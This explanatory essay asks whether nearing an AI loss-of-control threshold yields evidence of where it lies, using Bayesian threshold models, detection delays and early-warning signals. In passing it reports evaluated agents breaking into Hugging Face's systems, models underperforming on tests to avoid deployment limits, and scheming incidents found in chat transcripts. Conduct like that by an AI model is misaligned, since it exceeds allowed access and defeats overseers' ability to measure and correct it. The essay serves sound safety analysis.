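# Whether Approaching an AI Danger Threshold Reveals Where It Lies

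## What a danger threshold is, and what could reveal it

AI developers keep releasing increasingly capable models, and some researchers think people could eventually lose the ability to correct or stop them. The danger threshold is the level of capability at which that would happen. Nobody has located it, and some experts doubt that it exists. If approaching the threshold produces evidence of where it lies, developers can keep advancing and stop in time. Otherwise, they will get decisive evidence only after crossing it, when it is too late to use.

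### Loss of control

The standard name for the event people fear beyond the threshold is loss of control, but *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of the term in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international review of research on general-purpose AI, uses it for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up in 2025, uses a broader definition, under which it is enough that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

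The weaker definition describes a condition that people can be in without noticing, and the stronger one describes an event. The danger threshold is the level of AI capability, under given safeguards, at which the condition begins. Beyond it, people can no longer reliably correct or stop the systems they have built. Loss of control is the event, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. It could come months after the threshold is crossed, because a system that nobody could stop may go on doing useful work until somebody tries to stop it.

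In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems could not cause such an event. Loss of control would require a system to have sufficient capability, a propensity to use it against human intentions, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. Models showed early signs of the capabilities, mostly in laboratories, where they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. Agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent computing power.

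That summer, agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had now occurred together in a real system. People halted the agents, so this was not loss of control in the strong sense. But the Panel found that halting them does not guarantee that people can reliably control today's AI agents, let alone more capable ones. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety. The incident weakens February's judgement, which rested partly on these conditions having appeared only in rudimentary form and in the laboratory.

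### Three meanings of "threshold"

Writers use "threshold" to mean quite different things, and evidence that locates one kind of threshold may not help locate the others.

Sometimes "danger threshold" means a capability of the model itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists candidates, including autonomous planning, deception, evading oversight and self-replication, and most leading developers now test new models for some of these. A capability threshold is attractive because a developer can try to measure it before release. But experts do not agree on which combination of capabilities would be dangerous, or how much of each it would take. Capabilities may also interact in ways that nobody yet understands, so even with an agreed threshold it would be hard to tell when a model had passed it.

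Others place the threshold at the point where AI research progress begins to sustain itself. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, as opposed to today's AI-assisted kind. Whether progress sustains itself depends on the feedback gain, which is the further research progress that one unit of progress causes by making AI a better researcher. With a gain of 0.5, one unit brings half a unit more, then a quarter, then an eighth, for a total of two units including the first. With a gain of 1 or above, each step brings at least as much progress as the one before, so progress continues. Passing that point is not yet a loss of control, but capability could then climb faster than people can check the results, at a stage when Hendrycks and Khoja expect human oversight to be minimal.

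The danger threshold is the point at which capability outruns safeguards. Studying a model in isolation cannot locate it, because it moves when the safeguards change. The same model is more dangerous with access to cloud computing, where it could create new computing resources or copy itself elsewhere, than when it is limited to a customer-service chat. A developer can move the threshold further away with better monitoring or narrower permissions, or bring it closer without any new training by giving an existing model more access. Competition encourages developers to bring it closer, since safeguards take time and money. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that safeguards are not advancing at the pace of capabilities, which suggests that the distance to the threshold is shrinking but does not show how much remains.

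### Erosion without a line

Loss of control may be a matter of degree rather than a line that an AI system crosses. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) favours this view, and traces the idea of a line to the foundational literature of AI safety, in which a sufficiently capable system either remains under human control or does not. A chatbot that gets round a guardrail and a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown are both technically cases of loss of control. The paper cites a taxonomy from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, with three bands: deviation, which causes limited harm; bounded loss of control, which is severe and hard but not impossible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent.

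They also cite Kulveit and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that incremental improvements in AI could erode human influence over society without any AI system seeking power. Something similar already happens on a smaller scale in workplaces. Bollinger and colleagues found that as AI agents prove useful, the people in charge of them review their output less critically, lose track of what the agents have done, and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

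Gradual erosion of control can still have a threshold, though. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "decisive" loss of control, a quick and overt takeover, from an "accumulative" kind, in which vulnerabilities build up until a trigger point at which control is lost. On accounts with no trigger point, one can still ask when people would become unable to reverse what had happened, but the answer will be an imprecise range.

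### The cliff and the slope

*Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that we can't. Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to someone sprinting toward a cliff edge in darkness and fog, without knowing how far away it is. They note that chimpanzee brains are much like human brains but about a quarter of the size, and that human brains contain no extra module for being very smart. It would have been hard to tell from the brains alone which species would one day walk on the moon. Engineers likewise can't predict a new model's specific capabilities before they run it. So, they argue, AI development might get out of hand once AI can automate all of AI research, and this could happen quietly in a laboratory, with no conspicuous event beforehand.

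Others expect a gradual change. Gardels's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* reports a podcast interview in which Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, speaks of a transition after which "we no longer have a say in what happens", but says that such transitions are not sharp. Clara Collier's review of the book argued that if progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will get more than one chance to solve the problem. *Contra Collier on IABIED* quotes this argument to dispute it. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak disputes another of the book's images, a ladder in the dark on which every rung brings a reward until the top one explodes and kills everyone. He thinks experience with AI so far does not suggest a world like that.

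Barak's appeal to experience is weaker than it looks, because a climber on the exploding ladder would also have met only good rungs so far. Experience counts against the ladder only if it includes smaller, survivable failures that resemble the ones that would matter higher up. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that we can rely on it to include them. A passage from the book's online resources, which a commenter reproduced under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, divides history into a Before, when an AI is not yet powerful enough to kill its developers, and an After, when it is. According to the passage, developers must align the AI in the Before, and the alignment must then carry over to the conditions of the After. If those conditions differ enough, Collier's extra shots would be attempts at a different problem.

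Russell's description of the threshold as "not sharp" is less reassuring than it sounds, because he also describes an earlier transition that is much harder to perceive. It comes when the time left before AI reaches the loss-of-control level becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem. He says most of the people he talks to believe this has already happened. A gradual transition leaves room for warning signs, but it does not guarantee that anybody can read them. An article in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave unsettled, including what will happen before the first superhuman AI. Their critics have not settled that question either.

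Rival states have their own reason to care where the threshold lies. Hendrycks and his co-authors have proposed that states deter one another by sabotaging any rival project that looks like a bid for dominance through superintelligent AI, and Hendrycks and Khoja defend autonomous AI research as a red line for such sabotage. One critic objected that this research might run its course in days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, but they allow that if the line proves too close to superintelligence, states could agree on earlier ones "with wider safety margins". So the less states can see of the final stage before superintelligence, the earlier they must draw the line, and the more harmless research they will forbid. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold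 doubts that states see even the earlier stages well. Counting chips and data centres does not reveal a better algorithm, and senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek produced its cheap and capable R1 model in January 2025. A state that misreads its rival may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

### A scale from 0 to 100

To compare what different kinds of evidence could do, suppose that capability runs along a scale from 0 to 100, developers are at 0, safeguards stay as they are, and the danger threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale. This even spread is a prior, or a belief about the threshold's location before a given piece of evidence arrives. It gives a 10% chance that the threshold is below 10 and a 50% chance that it is below 50. The belief after the evidence arrives is the posterior. If an oracle announced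 that the threshold lay between 40 and 60, the posterior would be spread evenly over that range, and developers could go as far as 40 without risk of crossing it.

The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of further advance, that the threshold lies just ahead, given that nobody has crossed it yet. Under the even prior, the hazard rate at 0 is 1 in 100. After the oracle's announcement, it is zero until 40, where it jumps to 1 in 20. Evidence helps a developer largely by raising or lowering this rate before the next step.

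The even spread is a simplification, because nobody has a scale on which a unit means the same thing at 20 as at 80. The example also assumes that a threshold exists, whereas some experts think that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of no threshold would start with a hazard rate of 1 in 200. Safeguards also change in practice. Better monitoring might move the threshold from 60 to 70. If companies instead gave their agents wider permissions and it fell to 50, developers at 55 would be past it without having advanced.

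### What an approach could yield

Survival is the easiest evidence to obtain. Developers who reach level 30 with control intact can rule out every threshold location below 30, provided that they would have noticed the effects of a crossing by then. If there is a detection delay, meaning time between crossing the threshold and noticing any consequence, they can rule out only the levels they passed at least that long ago.

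A precursor signal would be far more useful. It is something observable that becomes more likely or stronger as the threshold nears, before anyone crosses it, as ice may creak before it breaks. Suppose the signal always begins exactly 10 units before the threshold. If it began at 50, the threshold would be at 60. If there were still no signal at 50, the threshold would be above 60. The difficulty is knowing the distance between the signal and the threshold, which people learned for ice because a great many of them fell through.

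Trends in capability show how fast developers are advancing and, if a dangerous ability grows steadily, roughly when it will arrive. They don't predict when an ability will arrive if it goes from nearly absent to reliable over a small increase in scale or training.

Researchers can test for dangerous abilities directly, without waiting for them to cause harm. But the model may recognise that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and experiments in which models scored lower than usual after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their deployment. A low score can therefore mean that a model is weak, or that it is capable but holding back.

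The remaining evidence comes from incidents, which show what systems do outside the laboratory. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched more than 183,000 publicly shared chatbot transcripts and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming (roughly, an AI system covertly working against what people want from it) between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period. That rise could come from systems nearing a danger threshold, from a growing number of users, or from people posting odd conversations online more often. The count also omits incidents that nobody noticed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. If so, the share of incidents that go unnoticed may be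 growing as the threshold nears.

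## What surviving each advance teaches about an unknown threshold

Farmers who pump fresh water from a coastal aquifer face an unknown threshold too. If the water level falls too far, seawater enters the aquifer and ruins the supply. Nobody knows that level in advance because nobody can fully map the underground flows, but the farmers can see how far the water has already fallen without harm. Economists have worked out what can be learned from such a record, and their reasoning also applies to AI developers who have released several generations of models and still control them.

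### When a crossing shows at once

*Endangered aquifers* (Tsur and Zemel, 2002) assumes that seawater floods in as soon as the groundwater falls to a critical level, so nobody can cross that level without noticing. *Endangered Species and Natural Resource Exploitation* (Tsur and Zemel, 1994) had already applied the idea to a river whose wildlife dies out if people divert too much water. In these models, the critical level exists from the start, but people don't know where it is. Tsur and Zemel treat greenhouse gases the same way in *Accounting for global warming risks*, where the uncertainty comes from not knowing what pollution level would trigger a disaster, rather than from chance in the climate itself.

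On the capability scale, let F(x) be the prior probability that the danger threshold lies at or below level x, and let f be the corresponding density. Suppose developers reach x and keep control. If the threshold were anywhere below x, they would have crossed it and seen the result, so their quiet arrival would have had probability zero. If it were anywhere above x, their quiet arrival was certain. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by these two numbers and rescales the result so that it adds up to one:

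density at s, after reaching x safely = f(s) / (1 − F(x)) for s above x, and 0 for s below x

Surviving an advance truncates the probability distribution for the threshold. It rules out the levels that developers have passed safely and scales up the probability of the rest. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100, the density starts at 1/100 everywhere. After developers reach 60 safely, the density is zero below 60 and 1/40 above. Each level still ahead is two and a half times as likely as before. The threshold is still as likely to lie between 60 and 70 as between 90 and 100, because a developer at 60 would have the same safe record whether the threshold was at 61 or 99.

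Beliefs about the threshold depend only on the furthest level reached. In the aquifer, that is the lowest point to which the water has ever fallen, so letting it recover and pumping it down to the same point again provides no new information. Likewise, if a crossing shows at once, ten years of safe use at level 60 provide no more information than a day. A longer safe record would justify more trust only if trouble could come late or at random, and the model excludes both.

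Tsur and Zemel analyse random trouble separately. Pollution from a nearby source might seep into the aquifer at any time, with a probability that depends on the water level. Harm can then occur at a level where the water once stood without harm. An unknown threshold is a step hazard, which developers face with each advance in capability, whereas random trouble is a state hazard, which they face in each month they spend at a given capability. Suppose the state hazard is known to be 2% a month. Developers have a 78% chance of getting through a year without trouble, and if they do, the thirteenth month is as dangerous as the first. So where there is also a state hazard, truncation overstates how much safety a clean record implies, because developers can still come to harm by staying at a level they reached safely.

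Tsur and Zemel found that planners never have a reason to revise their original plan as long as the disaster hasn't happened. Before they start, they can work out by truncation what they would believe if they reached 60 safely, and if they do reach it safely, that is what they believe. In Tsur and Zemel's words, the uncertainty is "resolved only by occurrence, when policy changes can no longer be useful".

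This weakens the case for going a little further and seeing how things look. If developers can observe only disaster or no disaster, and disaster is final, then those who go further will see nothing they couldn't have taken into account at the start. They may still be right to go further if the benefits are large enough, but they can't count what they will learn among those benefits.

People can use what they learn from crossing a threshold if they can repair the damage. Tsur and Zemel also consider an intrusion that the farmers can reverse, at a cost, by pumping in fresh water from elsewhere to drive back the salt. The farmers learn the critical level from the intrusion and stay above it afterwards. Clara Collier's argument that people will get more than one chance at the control problem depends on crossings of this kind, which people can both recognise and undo.

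If nothing goes wrong, planners who stop never find out how far they were from the threshold. In Tsur and Zemel's model, the best plan approaches its final water level more and more slowly without quite reaching it. If the critical level lies beyond that point, the planners never learn that their policy was safe. Developers who stopped at 60 when the threshold was at 95 would have given up a great deal for no gain in safety, and their record would look the same as if they had stopped just before the threshold.

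### One record, three priors

A developer can use truncation to update a prior but not to choose the initial one, and that choice matters more than one might expect. For example, three people might consider the same advance of ten units but disagree about where the threshold is likely to be.

The first holds the uniform prior from 0 to 100. The second thinks every unit of advance carries the same 2% hazard rate, which gives an exponential distribution with a mean of 50. The third has a heavy-tailed prior, meaning one that leaves a considerable chance of a very distant threshold. For this person, the probability that the threshold lies beyond x is 50/(50 + x), which is a half at 50 and still a third at 100. (The last two priors allow thresholds above 100, so the scale has no top for them.)

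| Prior | Chance that ten more units cross the threshold, from 0 | From 60 | From 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 100 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Exponential, mean 50 | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| Heavy-tailed, 50/(50 + x) | 17% | 8% | 7% |

All three people use truncation and have seen the same evidence. The first grows more alarmed with every safe step, because the threshold must be below 100 and fewer places remain for it. At 60, the next step covers ten of the remaining forty units. The second person's level of alarm never changes. The third grows calmer, and by 60 thinks the next step is about half as dangerous as the first step was.

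Suppose the third person thinks that every unit of advance is equally dangerous but doesn't know how dangerous. Their belief about the risk per unit follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 2%. Averaging over the possible rates gives exactly 50/(50 + x) as the probability of surviving x units. This explains their calm, because each safe unit is evidence that the common rate is low. After 60 safe units, their estimate has fallen from 2% to 1/110, or about 0.9%. People ordinarily reason from track records this way. A driver with sixty thousand safe miles is probably careful, and will therefore probably drive the next ten thousand safely.

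The inference depends on the danger staying the same. It does for the driver, whose next ten thousand miles resemble the last sixty thousand. Barak disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about whether AI's next steps will resemble its earlier ones, and neither side can settle this by citing the record, because they agree on what it contains.

Safely covering more than half the original scale gives only weak evidence about which of the three priors is best, and so about whether to be alarmed or calm. The chance of reaching 60 safely is 40% on the uniform prior, 30% on the exponential one and 45% on the heavy-tailed one. Someone who began by giving each a third of their belief would end up at 35%, 26% and 39%. Their estimate of the chance that a ten-unit advance would cross the threshold would rise from 15% at the start to 17% at 60.

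Doubting that there is a threshold doesn't remove the problem either. Suppose developers give a 50% chance to there being none, and spread the other 50% evenly from 0 to 100. Having reached 60 safely, they should raise their confidence that there is no threshold to 71%. Yet the chance of crossing one in the next ten units is now 7%, up from 5% for the first ten, because any threshold that does exist must lie within the remaining 40 units. A safe record can therefore justify growing optimism that there is no threshold without making the next step safer than the last.

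The economic models mostly leave out people who grow calmer with each advance they survive. Tsur and Zemel assume that the hazard rate never falls as the water level drops, and Liski and Salanié (2020), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, make the same assumption as the danger level rises. This allows the uniform and exponential priors but excludes the heavy-tailed one. The assumption seems reasonable for a physical system under growing strain. For AI it would be a substantive claim, and someone who is reassured by a safe track record would reject it.

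Survivors can rule out the threshold levels they have passed, even though only survivors can observe the record. Imagine a hundred worlds with thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 100, all of which advance to 60. Forty get there with control intact, and in all forty the threshold lies above 60. People there who rule out the lower levels are right every time, even though nobody in the other sixty worlds may be left to make the calculation. So, at least for truncation, there is little force in the objection that survivors can only ever observe survival. The papers on this selection effect disagree about its importance. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that we systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions when we estimate it from history, because nobody is around to record the ones that destroy all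 observers. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) denies that this produces a bias like ordinary survivorship bias. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) holds that observers have no special status here, since the same inference applies to anything that has gone through an uncertain selection. Loss of control also need not kill anyone immediately. People could easily be alive to notice it, in which case the anthropic shadow would not affect this record.

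### When a crossing does not show at once

The discussion so far has assumed that we notice a crossing as soon as it happens. Liski and Salanié write that beliefs of this kind match "the facts in most learning environments quite badly". Their example is the Greenland ice sheet. Some amount of warming will start an irreversible melt, but the ice responds so slowly that we may have passed that point decades ago. AI could have a similar lag if months pass after a crossing before anyone tries to stop the system.

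Liski and Salanié separate the moment at which people trigger a catastrophe from the moment at which it happens. Once the threshold is behind them, the catastrophe arrives after a random detection delay. (In their model people first notice the crossing when the catastrophe strikes.) The delay has a constant rate α, so its average length is 1/α. Let x be the highest level reached by time t, and T(s) the time at which people passed level s. The probability that nothing has happened by time t is then

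p(t) = 1 − F(x) + ∫ e^(−α(t − T(s))) f(s) ds, with the integral running over all levels s below x

The term 1 − F(x) covers thresholds still ahead, which can't have caused any trouble yet. The integral covers thresholds already crossed whose consequences have yet to appear. A level that people passed long ago contributes almost nothing, because a catastrophe triggered there would very probably have happened by now. A level that they passed last week contributes almost its full prior weight. The share of p(t) that comes from the integral is the probability that people have already crossed the threshold, given that they have noticed nothing:

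share already crossed = 1 − (1 − F(x)) / p(t)

Liski and Salanié call this the legacy of the past. If there is no delay, it is zero, and the formula reduces to truncation.

Suppose that developers jump from 0 to 60 in one go, under the uniform prior, and that the average delay is six months. At the moment of the jump, there is a 60% chance that they have crossed the threshold. If they have, the chance that nothing has happened a month later is e^(−1/6), or 0.85. The overall chance of a month without incident is therefore 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.85, or 0.91. After such a month, the developers are still more likely than not to be past the threshold, with a probability of (0.60 × 0.85)/0.91, or 56%.

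| Months since the jump to 60, with no sign of trouble | Chance of having crossed already | Chance that the next ten units hold the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 48% | 13% |
| 6 | 36% | 16% |
| 12 | 17% | 21% |
| 24 | 3% | 24% |

Developers learn little from a pause with no sign of a crossing unless the pause is long compared with the delay before a crossing shows. Two months after the jump, the chance of having crossed is still 52%, only four percentage points lower than after one month. After a year with no sign, it is down to 17%. After two years, the developers are nearly back to truncation, with a 24% chance of a crossing in the next ten units, compared with 25% when crossings show at once.

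A given level is less well tested if people reached it quickly. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) compares two paths to the same level. Survival is good evidence that the threshold is still ahead if most of the advance came early and a quiet period followed, but it is hardly evidence at all if almost all of the advance came recently.

Suppose three developers each spend a year getting from 0 to 60. One jumps at the start and then waits, one advances by five units every month, and one waits eleven months and then jumps. If none has seen any trouble by the end of the year, the early jumper has a 17% chance of being past the threshold, the steady one 39%, and the late jumper 56%. The early jumper was no more careful than the others, since all three took a 60% chance of crossing. Its chance of being past the threshold is now lower because it jumped early enough for most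 bad outcomes to have appeared by now, and it had less than an even chance of getting through the year without one. Surviving longer at a level is more reassuring because more of the developers who would have failed there have already failed.

For a developer advancing steadily, the untested stretch is roughly the pace multiplied by the average delay before trouble appears. At one unit a month and a six-month delay, about six units of recent progress are always untested, and the developer reaches 60 with a 13% chance of having already crossed the threshold, compared with 39% at five units a month. Developers who speed up therefore know less about whether they have crossed it, even if each model they release gets the same scrutiny as before, because trouble has less time to appear between releases.

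Both delay papers assume that the planner knows the average delay. That is a generous assumption for AI, where nobody has a long series of crossings to measure. If the developers who jumped to 60 believe the average delay is six months when it is really two years, then after a quiet year they will put the chance of having crossed at 17% when they should put it at 48%. If they instead start with even odds on the two averages, a quiet year could mean either that they are safe or that the delay is long, and it should leave them with a 36% chance of having crossed. It should also raise the probability they give the two-year average to 61%, and a longer delay makes silence weaker evidence of safety. They will therefore take longer to be reassured than developers who are sure the average is six months.

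### Acting while a catastrophe may already be under way

A month after the jump, the developers think it more likely than not that they are past the threshold. In Liski and Salanié's model, what they should do then depends on whether the eventual damage grows with the level at which it strikes. They compare the planner to a skater on thin ice who enjoys skating further out. If the ice has begun to crack, the skater may still be able to turn back before it breaks, which helps if the harm is smaller closer to shore but achieves nothing if the harm is the same everywhere.

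Liski and Salanié model a consumer who receives a steady benefit plus an extra one for each unit of advance, and who loses everything when the catastrophe comes. This extends an old problem about how to eat a cake of unknown size. If the best plan involves stopping, the consumer advances at full speed until some date and then stops for good. Surprisingly, the consumer becomes fatalistic and goes further before stopping when they think the catastrophe is more likely to be already on its way.

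The table above shows one of two reasons. A month after the jump, the next ten units have an 11% chance of crossing the threshold, while after two quiet years the same step has a 24% chance. The chance is lower in the first month because the threshold is probably already behind the developers, and they can't trigger the same catastrophe twice. The second reason to advance is that they can enjoy the benefits only until the catastrophe arrives. Developers who have advanced hastily therefore have more reason to keep hurrying, and among planners at the same level, those who have learned least about that level advance the furthest. Tsur and Zemel found something similar for random disasters that destroy an aquifer and whose probability doesn't depend on pumping. Since restraint can't prevent the loss, the best policy is to pump more than one would if there were no risk.

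If damage rises steeply with the level, the conclusion reverses. Planners who think a catastrophe may be under way should retreat, so that it does less harm when it comes. As months pass without a catastrophe, they grow more confident and eventually advance again. In one of Liski and Salanié's worked cases, the planner retreats at full speed, then returns at full speed to the starting level and stays there. Liski and Salanié apply this to Covid-19, where a strict lockdown can be the right response to a sudden surge in infections, even if society later accepts the same number of infections after learning that hospitals can cope. Society could also stay open at that number if it had reached it slowly.

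Such a planner treats the same level as an emergency in March and as normal in December because they know more by December, though they would seem confused to someone looking only at the levels. In Tankov and De Angelis's model, from *Climate risks, tipping points and emission reduction*, noisy measurements make it uncertain whether the climate has passed a tipping point, and the best policy also alternates between strong and weak measures as the perceived danger rises and falls.

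In Guillouet and Martimort's model, every action adds to a stock that never shrinks, so the planner cannot retreat and can choose only how fast to advance. Once the stock crosses the threshold, the rate at which a catastrophe arrives rises from zero to a fixed level, and the catastrophe ends all further benefits. If the planner knows that the threshold is ahead, they hold back because crossing it is irreversible. Uncertainty about where the threshold lies adds two more effects.

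The first is called the pseudo-learning effect. Surviving is good news because it suggests that the threshold is still ahead. The planner can then still avoid it for a while, which is a reason to slow down. This is the reverse of fatalism, and it corresponds to the rise from 11% to 24% in the last column of the table. The learning is only "pseudo" because the planner never observes the crossing itself and infers everything from the time that passes without a catastrophe.

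Guillouet and Martimort illustrate this with a planner who is initially 90% sure of having already passed the threshold and otherwise expects it at level 10. At first this planner acts about three times as vigorously as one who knows that the threshold is at 10 (1.85 against 0.59, where 2 would mean ignoring the future entirely). As nothing happens, the first planner becomes much less sure of having passed the threshold, and by time 4.9 that belief has fallen to about 6%. From then until they reach level 10, the first planner is the more cautious of the two. Part of this caution comes from having gone faster at the start, which leaves less distance before level 10. A planner who knew the threshold was there would also slow down on getting closer.

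The other effect appears at the far end of the range. Suppose a developer has advanced steadily to 95 on the scale from 0 to 100, at five units a month and with the six-month average delay, and has seen no sign of a crossing. If crossings showed at once, the developer would know that the threshold lay within the next five units and would have strong reason to be extremely cautious. With the delay, there is an 85% chance that the developer has already crossed it. Near the top of the range, the planner therefore gives up restraint because there is hardly anything left to protect. Guillouet and Martimort call this the end-of-support effect. Its size depends on the prior. In the example with only two possible locations, it changes the planner's last action before level 10 by about a millionth. When the threshold could lie anywhere in a continuous range, it removes all restraint by the time the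 planner reaches the top.

Near the top of the range, Guillouet and Martimort can also rank planners by what they know. A planner who knows where the threshold is does at least as well as one who finds out on crossing it, who in turn does at least as well as one who never finds out. In their model, a planner who learns that they have crossed the threshold benefits by no longer holding back, because nothing they do can now make the catastrophe less likely. The ranking therefore doesn't show that better detection of loss of control would make AI safer.

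Whether these policies suit AI depends on whether their assumptions hold for it. The fatalistic ones make sense only if crossing the threshold is final, meaning that restraint afterwards neither prevents the catastrophe nor makes it milder. That may be true of an AI system that has already copied itself beyond anyone's reach. It is less plausible for one that its developers can't reliably stop but have not yet tried to stop, or whose permissions they could still withdraw. Limiting what a system may do also moves the threshold further away, whereas the thresholds in both papers are fixed. In Liski and Salanié's model, a retreat can limit the damage, but the catastrophe still comes. Guillouet and Martimort mention a planner who might bring the stock back below the threshold after crossing it, but they leave that case as an open question when the threshold is uncertain. Yet it is the case that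 matters most in the months after a fast advance, when developers may have crossed the threshold without knowing it and might still be able to regain control.

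## Warning signs that strengthen as a threshold nears

Developers who learn only by surviving find out whether a step was safe after they have taken it. With a precursor signal, they could get some evidence beforehand. Suppose they have reached 60 safely, they would notice at once if they crossed the threshold, and there is a 25% chance that it lies within the next ten units. They also have a test that sounds an alarm 80% of the time if the threshold is within those ten units and 10% of the time if it is further on.

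In a hypothetical thousand groups of developers in this position, the next step would cross the threshold for 250, and the alarm sounds for 200 of those. The step is safe for the other 750, but the alarm sounds for 75 of them. So 73% of the 275 groups that hear an alarm are about to cross, compared with 7% of the 725 that don't hear one.

Under the uniform prior, surviving a step makes the next one look more dangerous, but a test that raises no alarm makes it look safer. The test also gives developers a reason to change their plans, which the planners in Tsur and Zemel's model never have. Developers who went from 60 to 90 without testing would have a 75% chance of crossing the threshold. If they tested before each ten-unit step and stopped for good at the first alarm, that chance would fall to 14%, but they would also have a 14% chance of stopping at a false alarm more than ten units short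 of the threshold.

These results depend on the figures of 80% and 10%, which developers can't learn from the test itself. To estimate them, somebody must have tried the test in many cases and later found out where each threshold was. Suppose the developers think their test is equally likely to be as good as described or worthless, with an alarm that sounds 10% of the time wherever the threshold is. If no alarm sounds, the chance of crossing falls only from 25% to 17%. Running a good test twice helps if its misses are random, since a second silence would lower the chance of crossing from 7% to 2%. It hardly helps if the test would miss the same danger every time.

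### Slower recovery near a tipping point

Scientists who study ecosystems and the climate have looked for a warning sign that doesn't require detailed knowledge of each system. Their best-known candidate is critical slowing down, in which a system that is losing stability recovers more slowly from small shocks. Researchers can measure this slowing before the system reaches its tipping point.

Suppose that a fraction a of any disturbance is still there one time step later. If a is 0.5, the disturbance halves at every step. If a is 0.9, halving takes nearly seven steps, and at 0.99 it takes 69. At 1 the system never recovers. Two statistics rise along the way. One is the lag-1 autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each reading and the one before it. In this simple system it equals a. The other is the variance, which rises because new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded:

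variance of the readings = variance of the shocks / (1 − a²)

The variance of the readings is 1.3 times that of the shocks when a is 0.5, 5.3 times when a is 0.9, and 50 times when a is 0.99.

These statistics are useful because they can change while the system still seems to work well. In *Indicators of resilience for autonomous control systems*, Van Beers, Kim and colleagues (2026) simulated a controller that balances a pendulum upright on a moving cart. They strengthened the force that tips the pendulum over and ran 100 noisy simulations at each strength. At twice the normal force, the controller held the pendulum as steady as it had at half the normal force, but the autocorrelation had risen from 0.73 to 0.79. At three times the normal force, the pendulum fell over in 98% of the runs. Someone monitoring the autocorrelation would have noticed the problem earlier than someone monitoring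 only the controller's errors.

### Drones and beehives

The idea has also worked on real machines. In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew an autonomous four-propeller drone 247 times, with its propellers intact or with 10% or 15% damage to the blade tips. The drone hovered or followed a set path, in still air or in wind. The paper's "loss of control" is mechanical and does not resemble an AI system resisting correction. The rotor speeds start to oscillate, the controller's corrections make the oscillation worse, and the drone shoots upwards. This happened consistently near 30% damage and occasionally at 15%.

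At 10% damage the drone still followed its path closely, but the autocorrelation of its rotor speeds had already risen. A damaged drone's autocorrelation is higher than an undamaged drone's 59% of the time at 10% damage and 76% of the time at 15%, where 50% would be chance. The early shift is real but small, so a single reading would make a poor alarm. The signal also worked when different safeguards moved the threshold. A similar drone with more tolerant control software could hover at 55% damage, and its autocorrelation also rose as the damage increased.

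Van Beers and colleagues point out that the signal doesn't show how far away the threshold is. Developers at 60 could learn from such a signal that the threshold was getting nearer, but not whether it was at 65 or 95. The method also needs a healthy system for comparison. A drone that was close to instability from the start might lose control before the autocorrelation changed noticeably.

A follow-up study, *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (Van Beers, Solanki and colleagues, 2026), moved from measuring stability to forecasting loss of control, with up to 0.9 seconds' warning. On one drone, which pilots had spun so fast that it tumbled, the forecaster caught all 34 losses of control and gave false alarms on two of the 11 safe flights. If the developers at 60 had a test with that record, an alarm would raise their estimated chance of crossing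 the threshold from 25% to 65%. That is less than the 73% in the invented example because the drone forecaster gave false alarms more often.

The forecaster did almost as well when the researchers replaced the crash data with an assumption from theory, that trouble begins when the autocorrelation gets close to 1. With this assumption, and some adjustment for one drone's different filters, it also caught all eight uncontrolled ascents on two other drones. This is the best evidence here that people could build an alarm for a threshold they have never crossed. It is still far from showing that such an alarm would work for AI, because the researchers had chosen the forecaster's settings on a drone that they had watched lose control 34 times, and then moved it to machines of the same general kind. A warning of 0.9 seconds is also long for a flight controller, but a company would probably need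 more time to respond.

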